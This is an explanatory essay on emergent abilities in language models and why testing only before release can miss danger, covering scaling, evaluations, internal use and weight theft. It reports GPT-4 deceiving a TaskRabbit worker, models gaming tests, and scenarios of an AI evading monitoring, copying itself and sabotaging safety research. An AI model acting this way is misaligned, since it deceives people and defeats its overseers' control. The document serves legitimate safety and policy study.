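# Emergent abilities as an objection to testing AI models only before release

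## How models are trained, tested and released, and what was proposed in 2023

Emergent abilities are abilities that large AI models have and smaller models of the same kind lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They became a policy issue in 2022 and 2023, when governments and AI companies were basing their plans for advanced AI on release tests, in which a developer checks a trained model for dangerous abilities before making it available outside the company. Critics, some of whom had helped write the plans, objected that such tests come too late. The dispute is mostly about language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and depends on how companies build them.

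### Training, scale and loss

A language model estimates which token, meaning a word or part of a word, comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During a training run, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more probable. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. A run can take several months, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Developers commonly save a copy of the model partway through, called a checkpoint, to see how training is going. A checkpoint is a working model that its developer can test like any other.

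Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Training the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a trained one costs far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it.

Developers measure the size of a training run by its computation, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This measure is useful because loss falls so regularly as computation grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this scaling law as L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is the computation, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to a series of small runs. Because b is negative, the loss falls toward c as C grows, but never below it. If b were −0.1, an invented value, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the part of the loss above c by about a fifth. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its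 final loss with high accuracy by fitting the curve to runs that used up to ten thousand times less computation.

A forecast of loss does not show what a model will be able to do, so OpenAI also tried to forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short Python programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. It registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group OpenAI displayed and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI could fit its curve only to problems that every small model solved at least once, given enough tries, so the method cannot forecast an emergent ability that the small models lack altogether. The company also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example,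 earlier models had got worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

After this long first stage, called pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on selected data or on people's ratings of its answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning on human ratings, so abilities of that sort were already in the weights at the end of pre-training. Fine-tuning can also add skill, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that customers often fine-tune a model on their own data to improve it at a particular task.

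Developers do not release a model as soon as they finish it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it launched GPT-4. Between finishing a model and releasing it, the developer's own staff and systems can already use it, which is called internal use. Release begins when the developer makes the model available outside the company, either in a product, through an interface that lets other firms' software send it requests, or by publishing the weights. Much of the literature calls release "deployment" and internal use "internal deployment".

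### What a test for dangerous capabilities looks like

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities is a set of tasks that tests whether a model can do things that would suffice for severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) treats whether the model is inclined to do them as a separate question. It lists nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation (the ability of a model to spread copies of itself). It defines extreme risks as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for harm on that scale, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

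Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the organisation METR, tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 test, as OpenAI described it, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The evaluators tested whether this system, on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. In one task the model needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment, and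 the worker supplied the answer.

ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own, but OpenAI reported two limits on the test that weaken this finding. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems.

In December 2023 the team gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues). They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a file system to using a phishing email to get the login of a real student, who had consented. When a model refused, the overseers rewrote its refusal as a statement that it would make a plan, because they wanted to measure ability, not willingness. The agents completed only the easiest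 tasks. In the phishing run, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the student's name.

Kinniment and colleagues, who had carried out the best-known release test of the year, concluded that these agents were far from able to survive and spread on their own. They warned that their tests set no upper limit on what someone could build from the same models with more fine-tuning or better supporting software. They thought the results gave little assurance about a next generation, trained with perhaps a hundred times the effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms), unless developers also ran tests during pre-training.

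### The workflow proposed in May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes, already proposed testing before the large training run. The developer would first study weaker models, both those from previous runs and experimental ones leading up to the new run, and try to forecast how the planned model will score. This includes looking for tasks on which models get worse or more dangerous as they grow. The developer would then use the results to assess the risks of the run, and should delay it if they are sufficiently worrying.

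The paper says researchers could repeat the dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals during the training run, but it doesn't specify an interval. If a result is bad, the developer should pause training. It can then look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. In a mature system of regulation, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

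The developer then uses a risk assessment to decide whether to release the model and, if so, with which safeguards. The assessment draws on the developer's own tests, research by outsiders with access to the model, and independent audits. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum duration for this stage. They expect a safe release to be gradual, starting with a small group of users and widening access as evidence accumulates. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, designs new tests in response, and tests again before any update that could raise the risk. They add that even internal use of highly capable models, especially as coding assistants for AI researchers, could require tests beforehand, since a model might insert subtle vulnerabilities into code.

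The paper acknowledges a weakness in its first step: some abilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes forecasting from smaller models much harder. Tests at intervals during training rely less on such forecasts because they examine the large model itself, so much depends on whether a developer runs them and how often. The paper also warns that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could, in the extreme case, lead to actual proliferation.

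Anderljung and colleagues made a similar proposal for regulators. They recommended testing for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, and thought it might be sensible to require assessments partway through. One of their reasons was that a model can be stolen before its release.

### What the political commitments kept

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies promised red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model do harm, by their own staff and by outsiders (White House,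 *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The topics were close to those of Shevlane and colleagues and included the capacity of models to "self-replicate". The promise applied only to "major public releases" of models more powerful overall than any released by then, so it did not cover a model that a company trained and kept for its own use.

The commitments did include security measures for the period before release. Companies were to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it and set up a programme to detect insider threats. Without a test at that stage, a company could be guarding a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous.

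The second set of documents came from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the participating countries affirmed that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle" and said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records what ten countries, the European Union and the leading companies agreed on testing. It calls for rigorous assessment of new models "before and after they are deployed", with governments taking part. A minister told the UK Parliament that companies had also committed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models before deployment. AISI reported in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment.

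Side by side, the proposal and the two political texts ask for the following:

| Stage | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | White House, July 2023 | UK government, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | Tests of weaker models, forecast for the new one | No test | No test |
| During the run | Tests at regular intervals | No test | No test |
| Before internal use | Possibly tests, for highly capable models | No test | No test |
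| Before release | Risk assessment based on internal and external tests | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Tests by developers and governments |
| After release | Monitoring, new tests, continuous review | Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Further tests |

On the first day at Bletchley, a roundtable chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed unpredictable "leaps" in capability. The summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records that developers would very likely continue to be surprised by their own systems and that new models needed rigorous testing in secure conditions. The statement on testing, issued the next day, still set no test point during training.

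Ahead of the 2023 summit, the UK government published a list of possible safety practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It recommended testing models at several checkpoints, during and after training and fine-tuning and again after release. In the notes to its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government wrote that the list was not policy "that must be enacted". At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks "before and during training", though only "as appropriate", according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025).

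The objection to relying on release tests combines two claims. The first is that nobody can reliably forecast abilities, because some appear abruptly as models grow, so neither smaller models nor earlier tests give dependable warning of a dangerous one. The second is that harm can occur before release, during training, through internal use or after a theft of the weights, when even a perfect release test would come too late. A rival to the first claim is that many of the abrupt jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only for a wholly correct answer, and that the same models improve steadily when scored with partial credit. If the rival claim is right, forecasting from smaller models is more promising, but a stolen or internally used model is as dangerous as before.

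## The case that abilities appear abruptly and cannot be forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and its performance on a set of problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. Critics of forecasting worry about the abilities that such forecasts don't cover. A year before GPT-4 came out, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models combine a highly predictable loss with unpredictable performance on particular tasks.

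A model's loss can fall smoothly while a specific ability appears abruptly, because loss is an average over all the text the model predicts, and any one task makes up a tiny part of that text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and that learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, too little to see on a graph, although the model has gone from being unable to add to adding perfectly. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting the average for the season.

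Published results include three examples of abrupt gains. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, comes in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Gopher, a model from the British company DeepMind, showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25%. All its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The third example, a Google model that writes programs, showed a smaller jump. The share of its programs that solved the problem barely changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

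Loss is predictable, and lower loss tends to go with better results on average, so a company can estimate what a larger model will be worth before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues expected this to drive rapid development, while the consequences of releasing each new model stayed hard to anticipate.

None of the three abilities is dangerous, but the worry was that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, absent from every smaller model the developer had studied. The paper's evidence for this is weaker, because the harm it tracked most directly, the toxicity of the models' text, rose smoothly with model size.

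### How Wei and colleagues measured emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues generalised from such examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They started from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's idea that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour, which goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. For language models, Wei and colleagues narrowed the idea to abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones.

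"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" compiles published results from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one company trained in much the same way. For each task, the paper plots each model's score against the computation used to train it. Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. The paper calls an ability emergent if scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above that level.

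Eight tasks showed this pattern. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and LaMDA until about 10^23. On MMLU, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, averaged over all subjects, while versions trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Other tasks included unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian, and answering truthfully where many people hold false beliefs.

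The table gives five of the abilities. The last column is a calculation from the operations that Wei and colleagues list for each model.

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Training operations | Increase over next smaller model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
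| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Truthful answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| Judging word meaning in context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

Some of these gaps are so wide that we cannot tell from the data whether an ability jumped suddenly or improved steadily. No Gopher model in the comparison falls between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so truthfulness could have improved gradually somewhere in that range. Even the arithmetic result depends partly on a gap, since GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit sums right at 13 billion parameters and made most of its gain in the 14-fold step to its largest version. But a developer whose next model will use ten or forty times as much computation as its last also has no models in between to learn from.

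Wei and colleagues also looked for a pattern in which abilities emerge by sorting the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many researchers, by how scores changed with scale. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. On 42 of those 67, no model before Google's PaLM had beaten chance. No model at all beat chance on another 45 tasks, and 40 fitted none of these groups. The sorting took some judgement because "near random" has no exact boundary, so two of the authors had to agree on every task they labelled emergent.

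The paper reported no clear trend in the types of task that would help a developer guess which abilities would emerge next. Emergence was most common in tasks that the contributors had labelled as analogical reasoning, word meaning, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was relatively rare in arithmetic and mathematics, although some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. The paper described the 45 flat tasks, which included Sudoku and finding a checkmate in one move, as prime candidates to emerge next.

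"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" offers only partial explanations for the sudden jumps in scores. A problem that takes a certain number of steps in sequence may require a network with about that many layers, and a test of knowledge may require enough parameters to store the facts. The paper also considers whether all-or-nothing scoring created the jumps, as critics would soon argue. It reports that loss on six of the tasks improved even where scores stayed flat, but says this gives no way to predict the scale at which a score will jump.

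The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data or differences in design. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first worked only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. These results weaken the idea that emergent abilities belong only to large models. They also make forecasting harder, because a threshold measured on one model family may not hold for the next. A rule that covers only the largest models could miss a smaller one that has acquired the ability.

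### The Word in Context case

The last row of the table covers Word in Context, a test on which the model's builders misjudged how scale would affect performance. Each question gives two sentences that contain the same word, and the model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. There are only two possible answers, so guessing gets half of the questions right.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and reported that it did little better than chance on this test, which they found striking given its strong results on many others. GPT-3 scored 48.6% with one solved example in the prompt and 55.3% with several. According to Wei and colleagues, the higher score did not seem to result from scale and did not hold up on a separate set of test questions.

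Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3's design might explain why it did badly on tasks that involve comparing two passages. GPT-3 predicts each token only from the tokens before it, while a bidirectional model also uses the tokens after it. GPT-3 was also not trained with a denoising objective, which teaches a model to restore deliberately damaged text. The researchers proposed building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

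For a while, larger models seemed to support them. In January 2022, Microsoft and Nvidia's paper *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* described a model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. The model scored 51.3% with one example and 58.5% with several. The task was possible, since a system other researchers had trained on labelled examples reached 77.9%. Chinchilla, which took nearly twice as much computation as GPT-3, also failed to beat chance with one example.

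Google then trained PaLM, which predicts text in one direction, as GPT-3 does. Training the version with 62 billion parameters took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly the same as GPT-3. Training the version with 540 billion took 2.5 × 10^24, and its score rose well above chance without the large design changes that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

A forecaster in 2020 would have seen flat performance across the sizes of GPT-3 and had a plausible explanation for it from the people who built the model. Both would have led to the wrong prediction. But the number of parameters was not enough by itself to solve the problem, since the Microsoft and Nvidia model had almost as many as PaLM and stayed near chance with one example. The comparison within the PaLM family is cleaner because Google trained all three sizes on the same number of tokens, but it is a single case that Wei and colleagues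 picked with hindsight.

### Abilities that testers did not look for, or did not know how to find

Increasing a model's scale can produce unexpected abilities, but developers can also miss an ability because nobody thought to test for it or because nobody yet knows how to bring it out.

To study untested abilities, Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Developers do not normally use language models for this task, and the researchers thought nobody should. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial system called COMPAS had scored for this risk. They gave models of increasing size the same short descriptions of defendants that earlier researchers had given to human volunteers.

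Accuracy rose with model size, and so did bias. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was 63% accurate, compared with 66% for COMPAS. COMPAS wrongly predicted that Black defendants would offend again 1.92 times as often as it did for white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 2.21 when the description mentioned race and 1.5 when it did not. The researchers warned that datasets of this kind contain errors and biases, so the figures are weak evidence about real courts.

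The experiment matters here because nobody had trained the models for this task, and a developer who did not test for the ability would never have learned of it. The racial disparity grew smoothly with model size once models reached about 12 billion parameters, but it would still have surprised anyone who had not measured it.

A more practical example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for that purpose. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so a game that seemed to have one narrow use gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities. Anderljung and colleagues concluded more generally that there are so many possible tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible.

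Other abilities stay hidden until someone finds the right technique. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before answering. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that the technique could significantly improve its performance. The weights had not changed, so any test of GPT-3 from those months understated what people could get from it. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for this gap between what a model can do and what researchers know it can do.

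Anderljung and colleagues list several ways besides fine-tuning to get more out of a model after release. Developers can connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or build it into a larger program that calls it repeatedly. They can also have a language model write and compare prompts to find the best one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that a company discovers some of a model's abilities only after putting it in front of a million people.

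Some techniques for improving models also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting outperformed ordinary prompting in LaMDA only from about 10^23 training operations. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at about 10^23 operations. A developer who tried either technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and would then have underestimated the large model.

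How much a release test helps depends on why the ability was unexpected. If an ability appears only at scale, tests on smaller models miss it, but a test of the finished model can find it. If the ability is not on the evaluators' list, changing when they test does not help. If someone discovers a better technique for using the model after the test, the result is out of date. The argument about scoring applies mainly to abilities that appear at scale. It does little to answer the crime-prediction and chain-of-thought cases, where people had not thought to try the relevant task or technique.

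### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

By July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues were using this research to argue for regulation. They called the possibility that dangerous abilities arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, during development or after release, the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They reproduced graphs from Wei and colleagues and cited works including Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) in support of the claim of sudden gains, but noted that this claim was disputed.

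People's forecasts had also fallen short. Steinhardt wrote that progress on machine-learning tests came much faster than forecasters expected, and that he had expected even less progress than they had. Gopher and Chinchilla beat the forecasts for MMLU, and GPT-4 later scored far higher than both. These misses concern the speed of progress, so they do not prove that any ability appeared abruptly, but they do count against relying on forecasts when deciding whether to test.

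Anderljung and colleagues argued that if nobody can predict a model's abilities from its design or from smaller models, someone has to test the model itself before the public gets it. Regulation that requires too little testing before release may therefore allow the release of a model that poses severe risks. They also thought regulators should assume, without waiting for proof, that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous. Since there was no rigorous way to tell in advance which planned models would be dangerous, they considered a rule based on training computation, with 10^26 operations as an example, which a regulator could apply before training began. They acknowledged that better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation each year, so models below the threshold would gradually become more capable.

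The same premise counts against relying on release tests. If developers cannot forecast dangerous abilities, they will not know before training which runs need special security or closer supervision. They will learn this only by testing, and if they first test after training, a dangerous model may already have existed for some time without anyone treating it as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues warned that people may not know how important it was to keep a model from spreading until someone has already published, copied or stolen it.

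Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities that arise "unpredictably and undetected", and these two properties affect release tests differently. If a dangerous ability is only hard to predict, a thorough test of the finished model can catch it, and the case for release tests is strong. If it is also hard to detect, because the evaluators do not know what to ask or how to ask it, a model can pass and still be dangerous. More thorough testing then reduces the risk, but a pass does not prove that the model is safe.

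Their own proposals allow for the possibility that a release test can miss something important. If a risk assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, the developer would monitor the released model for, say, 12 months before treating it as safe. Developers would also repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, to account for new techniques. But these measures come too late for a model whose weights are already public, since the developer can no longer withdraw it.

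Shevlane and colleagues, who had made evaluation central to their plan two months earlier, listed emergence among the limits of evaluation, along with abilities that get worse as models grow and then improve again. A developer who studied only models up to the low point would wrongly predict further decline. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much trust in its results could lead companies to release risky models with a false sense of security.

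Neither group claimed that a dangerous ability had already appeared in this way. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model so far seemed to have abilities dangerous enough to concern them. The evidence comes from arithmetic, exams and word puzzles, so applying it to weapons design or hacking is an argument by analogy. The analogy has some force, because Ganguli and colleagues' explanation, that one task is a tiny share of what a model learns to predict, applies as much to harmful tasks as to harmless ones. But it shows only that a dangerous ability could appear without warning, not how likely that is. A test designed for a particular danger, with steps of graded difficulty, might still show signs of the ability earlier than a general exam does.

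## The case that danger begins before release

Anderljung and colleagues addressed harm before release when they considered whether governments should license highly capable models. Governments could license release, much as regulators approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments might also need to license the development of models that could cause large-scale harm.

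One of their reasons was again that someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Another was that developers let paid testers and their own staff use a model before releasing it widely, so development and release overlap. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to develop intellectual property to sell.

Some existing rules apply before a product is released. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, assess their security and accept inspections. Regulators act early because the aircraft or germ can do harm while its developer is still working on it. Whether AI needs similar rules depends on whether a model can do harm while only its developer has it.

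Writers on the subject describe three ways a model could be dangerous before release. It could act harmfully while its developer trains or tests it, the developer's own use of it could lead to harm, or someone could steal its weights.

### Harm during training and testing

A model's opportunities matter as well as its abilities. In a 2023 framework for auditing AI, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, called these opportunities "affordances", meaning the resources a system has for affecting the world. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo report on internal use, applies the term to resources such as computing power, access to databases and permission to run code.

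A model has almost no means of affecting the world if nobody acts on the text it produces. Evaluators often have to provide some, because they cannot find out whether a model can act in the world without letting it try. When ARC tested GPT-4, for example, the model sent a false excuse to a real TaskRabbit worker. Shevlane and colleagues use this test to illustrate how evaluations expose a model to the outside world, and warn that such tests could distress the people involved.

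Evaluators may also fine-tune a model on dangerous tasks to find out how much it could do, which makes the model more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more harmful or transmissible to study it. They suggest that this kind of model testing may need very high security.

A model might also escape. Self-proliferation, as Shevlane and colleagues describe it, includes a model breaking out of a computer system, through a software flaw or by winning over an engineer, and copying out its own weights. They therefore advise developers to treat the model as a possible attacker, alongside dishonest staff and outside hackers. They also advise developers to control its access to networks, monitor its behaviour and be able to disable it quickly.

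Long before 2023, researchers had suggested why a model might try to escape. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a model might behave well in training for the wrong reasons, such as to earn a high score. Stix and colleagues draw on both ideas. Shevlane and colleagues add that such a model might deliberately behave well in a test if it could recognise it as one, so a release test could mislead the developer as well as come too late.

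When Shevlane and colleagues wrote, the evidence for this danger was thin. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested later that year were far from able to survive and spread on their own. The danger is no longer hypothetical. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026.

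### Internal use, especially for code and AI research

Shevlane and colleagues worry that a coding assistant might plant vulnerabilities. This would be especially serious at an AI company, where code controls the security systems and trains the next model. A planted bug could keep doing damage after the company retired the model that wrote it, and testing the model before release would not remove the bug.

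Stix and colleagues give several reasons why a model could be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which developers have trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. The model may have access to the company's computing power and code, and permission to change that code. If nobody sets limits, it might be able to alter its own training or the systems that monitor it. Companies also have less reason to make an internal model safe, because no customers will judge them on it.

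The version that a company tests before release may differ from the one its staff use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had helpful-only versions of Claude Mythos Preview while it was still training the standard one. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that test results from the end of development probably reveal little about the original model, especially if the developer has since fine-tuned it for safety.

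How long companies use models only internally varies widely. For GPT-4 it was about six months. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues think these periods have generally become shorter, and cite the three weeks that outside evaluators had with GPT-5 before its release, but they acknowledge that OpenAI may have tested the model for longer.

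Mythos Preview also shows that a company can withhold a model from wide release because it is dangerous and still use it internally. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

Stix and colleagues worry most about companies that use models to do AI research. In their main scenario, a company tells a system to improve the company's AI research and development. The system does well, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. If quietly getting around these obstacles helps it succeed, further training strengthens the habit. Eventually it hides copies of itself, tampers with the monitoring and sabotages safety research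 that might expose it. All of this happens before release, and the company may never release the system.

Stix and colleagues also calculate how fast such research could go. One estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. They suppose that an AI system raises the yearly reduction from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company would then make a year's progress in six months, and staff would have half as long to check each new system. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but tripling the rate would give a yearly factor of 3^3 = 27, and a year's progress would take four months. Both figures rest on the assumption that AI can speed up research this much, and the calculation is not evidence that it can.

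In their other scenario, the danger comes from people using a model that does what they want. An executive and a few trusted researchers have sole access to their company's next system and use it to gain power, perhaps even over an elected government. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot, but a capable enough AI system could do much of their work. Tests for disobedience would not detect the problem, and the group would have no reason to submit the model to a release test.

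These scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether companies check internal models less carefully than released ones. Monitoring could prevent some of the harm without testing the model's abilities, but it has weaknesses. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

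### Theft of the weights

People who worried about the long-term risks of AI were discussing theft well before the proposals of 2023. A 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser encouraged people to pursue careers in information security to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, followed up in May 2022 with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They saw a large risk that skilled attackers would hack companies developing artificial general intelligence, or their suppliers, to gain an edge.

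They reasoned that if attackers can steal the results of AI research, the leading companies lose part of their lead and feel more pressure to hurry, and less careful developers get powerful systems sooner. Good security would ease that pressure. This reasoning applies even if no one uses a stolen model as a weapon.

A reader of Ladish and Heim's post on the forum LessWrong agreed that dangerous models should not leak, but objected that very little research that advances AI spreads through espionage. The objection has some force against the worry about stolen ideas, since companies and universities had published many of their methods. It is weaker against the worry about stolen weights, because a thief who copies the weights avoids paying for the training run that someone working from a paper would still need.

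In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues applied the same concern to regulation. They argued that criminals and states had often stolen digital property of comparable value, and that the incentive to steal models would grow as models became more useful and more expensive to build. They added that "theft is feasible before deployment", because the weights can be copied as soon as they exist. They recommended that if an assessment found a severe risk the developer could not reduce, the developer should withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

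RAND, an American research organisation, studied how a company could protect its model weights, and published an interim report in 2023 and a final one, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. In the final report, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to try to steal a company's weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company could match the level to the danger of its model, but if it first tests the model just before release, it has to choose a level before it knows how dangerous the model is.

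Companies may not be able to reach the highest level of security. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk about companies' safety policies, Christopher Painter of METR said that people disagree about whether a company can stop a determined state, or how long it could hold out. In the discussion of Ladish and Heim's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company could not secure this kind of work and that success would take extraordinary effort. If even that effort is not enough, the only reliable way to keep a state from stealing a dangerous model is not to train it, and a company would have to make that decision using forecasts or tests done before the training run.

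Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder, so they concentrate on insiders, meaning staff or contractors who could copy the weights or help outsiders do it. If they are right, theft does not become less likely at release, which limits the argument from theft. But that argument requires only that theft is already possible before release, which they accept.

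### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a language model's weights followed Meta's announcement of LLaMA in February 2023. Meta did not publish the weights but let researchers apply for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anyone could then copy them, and Meta could not take them back.

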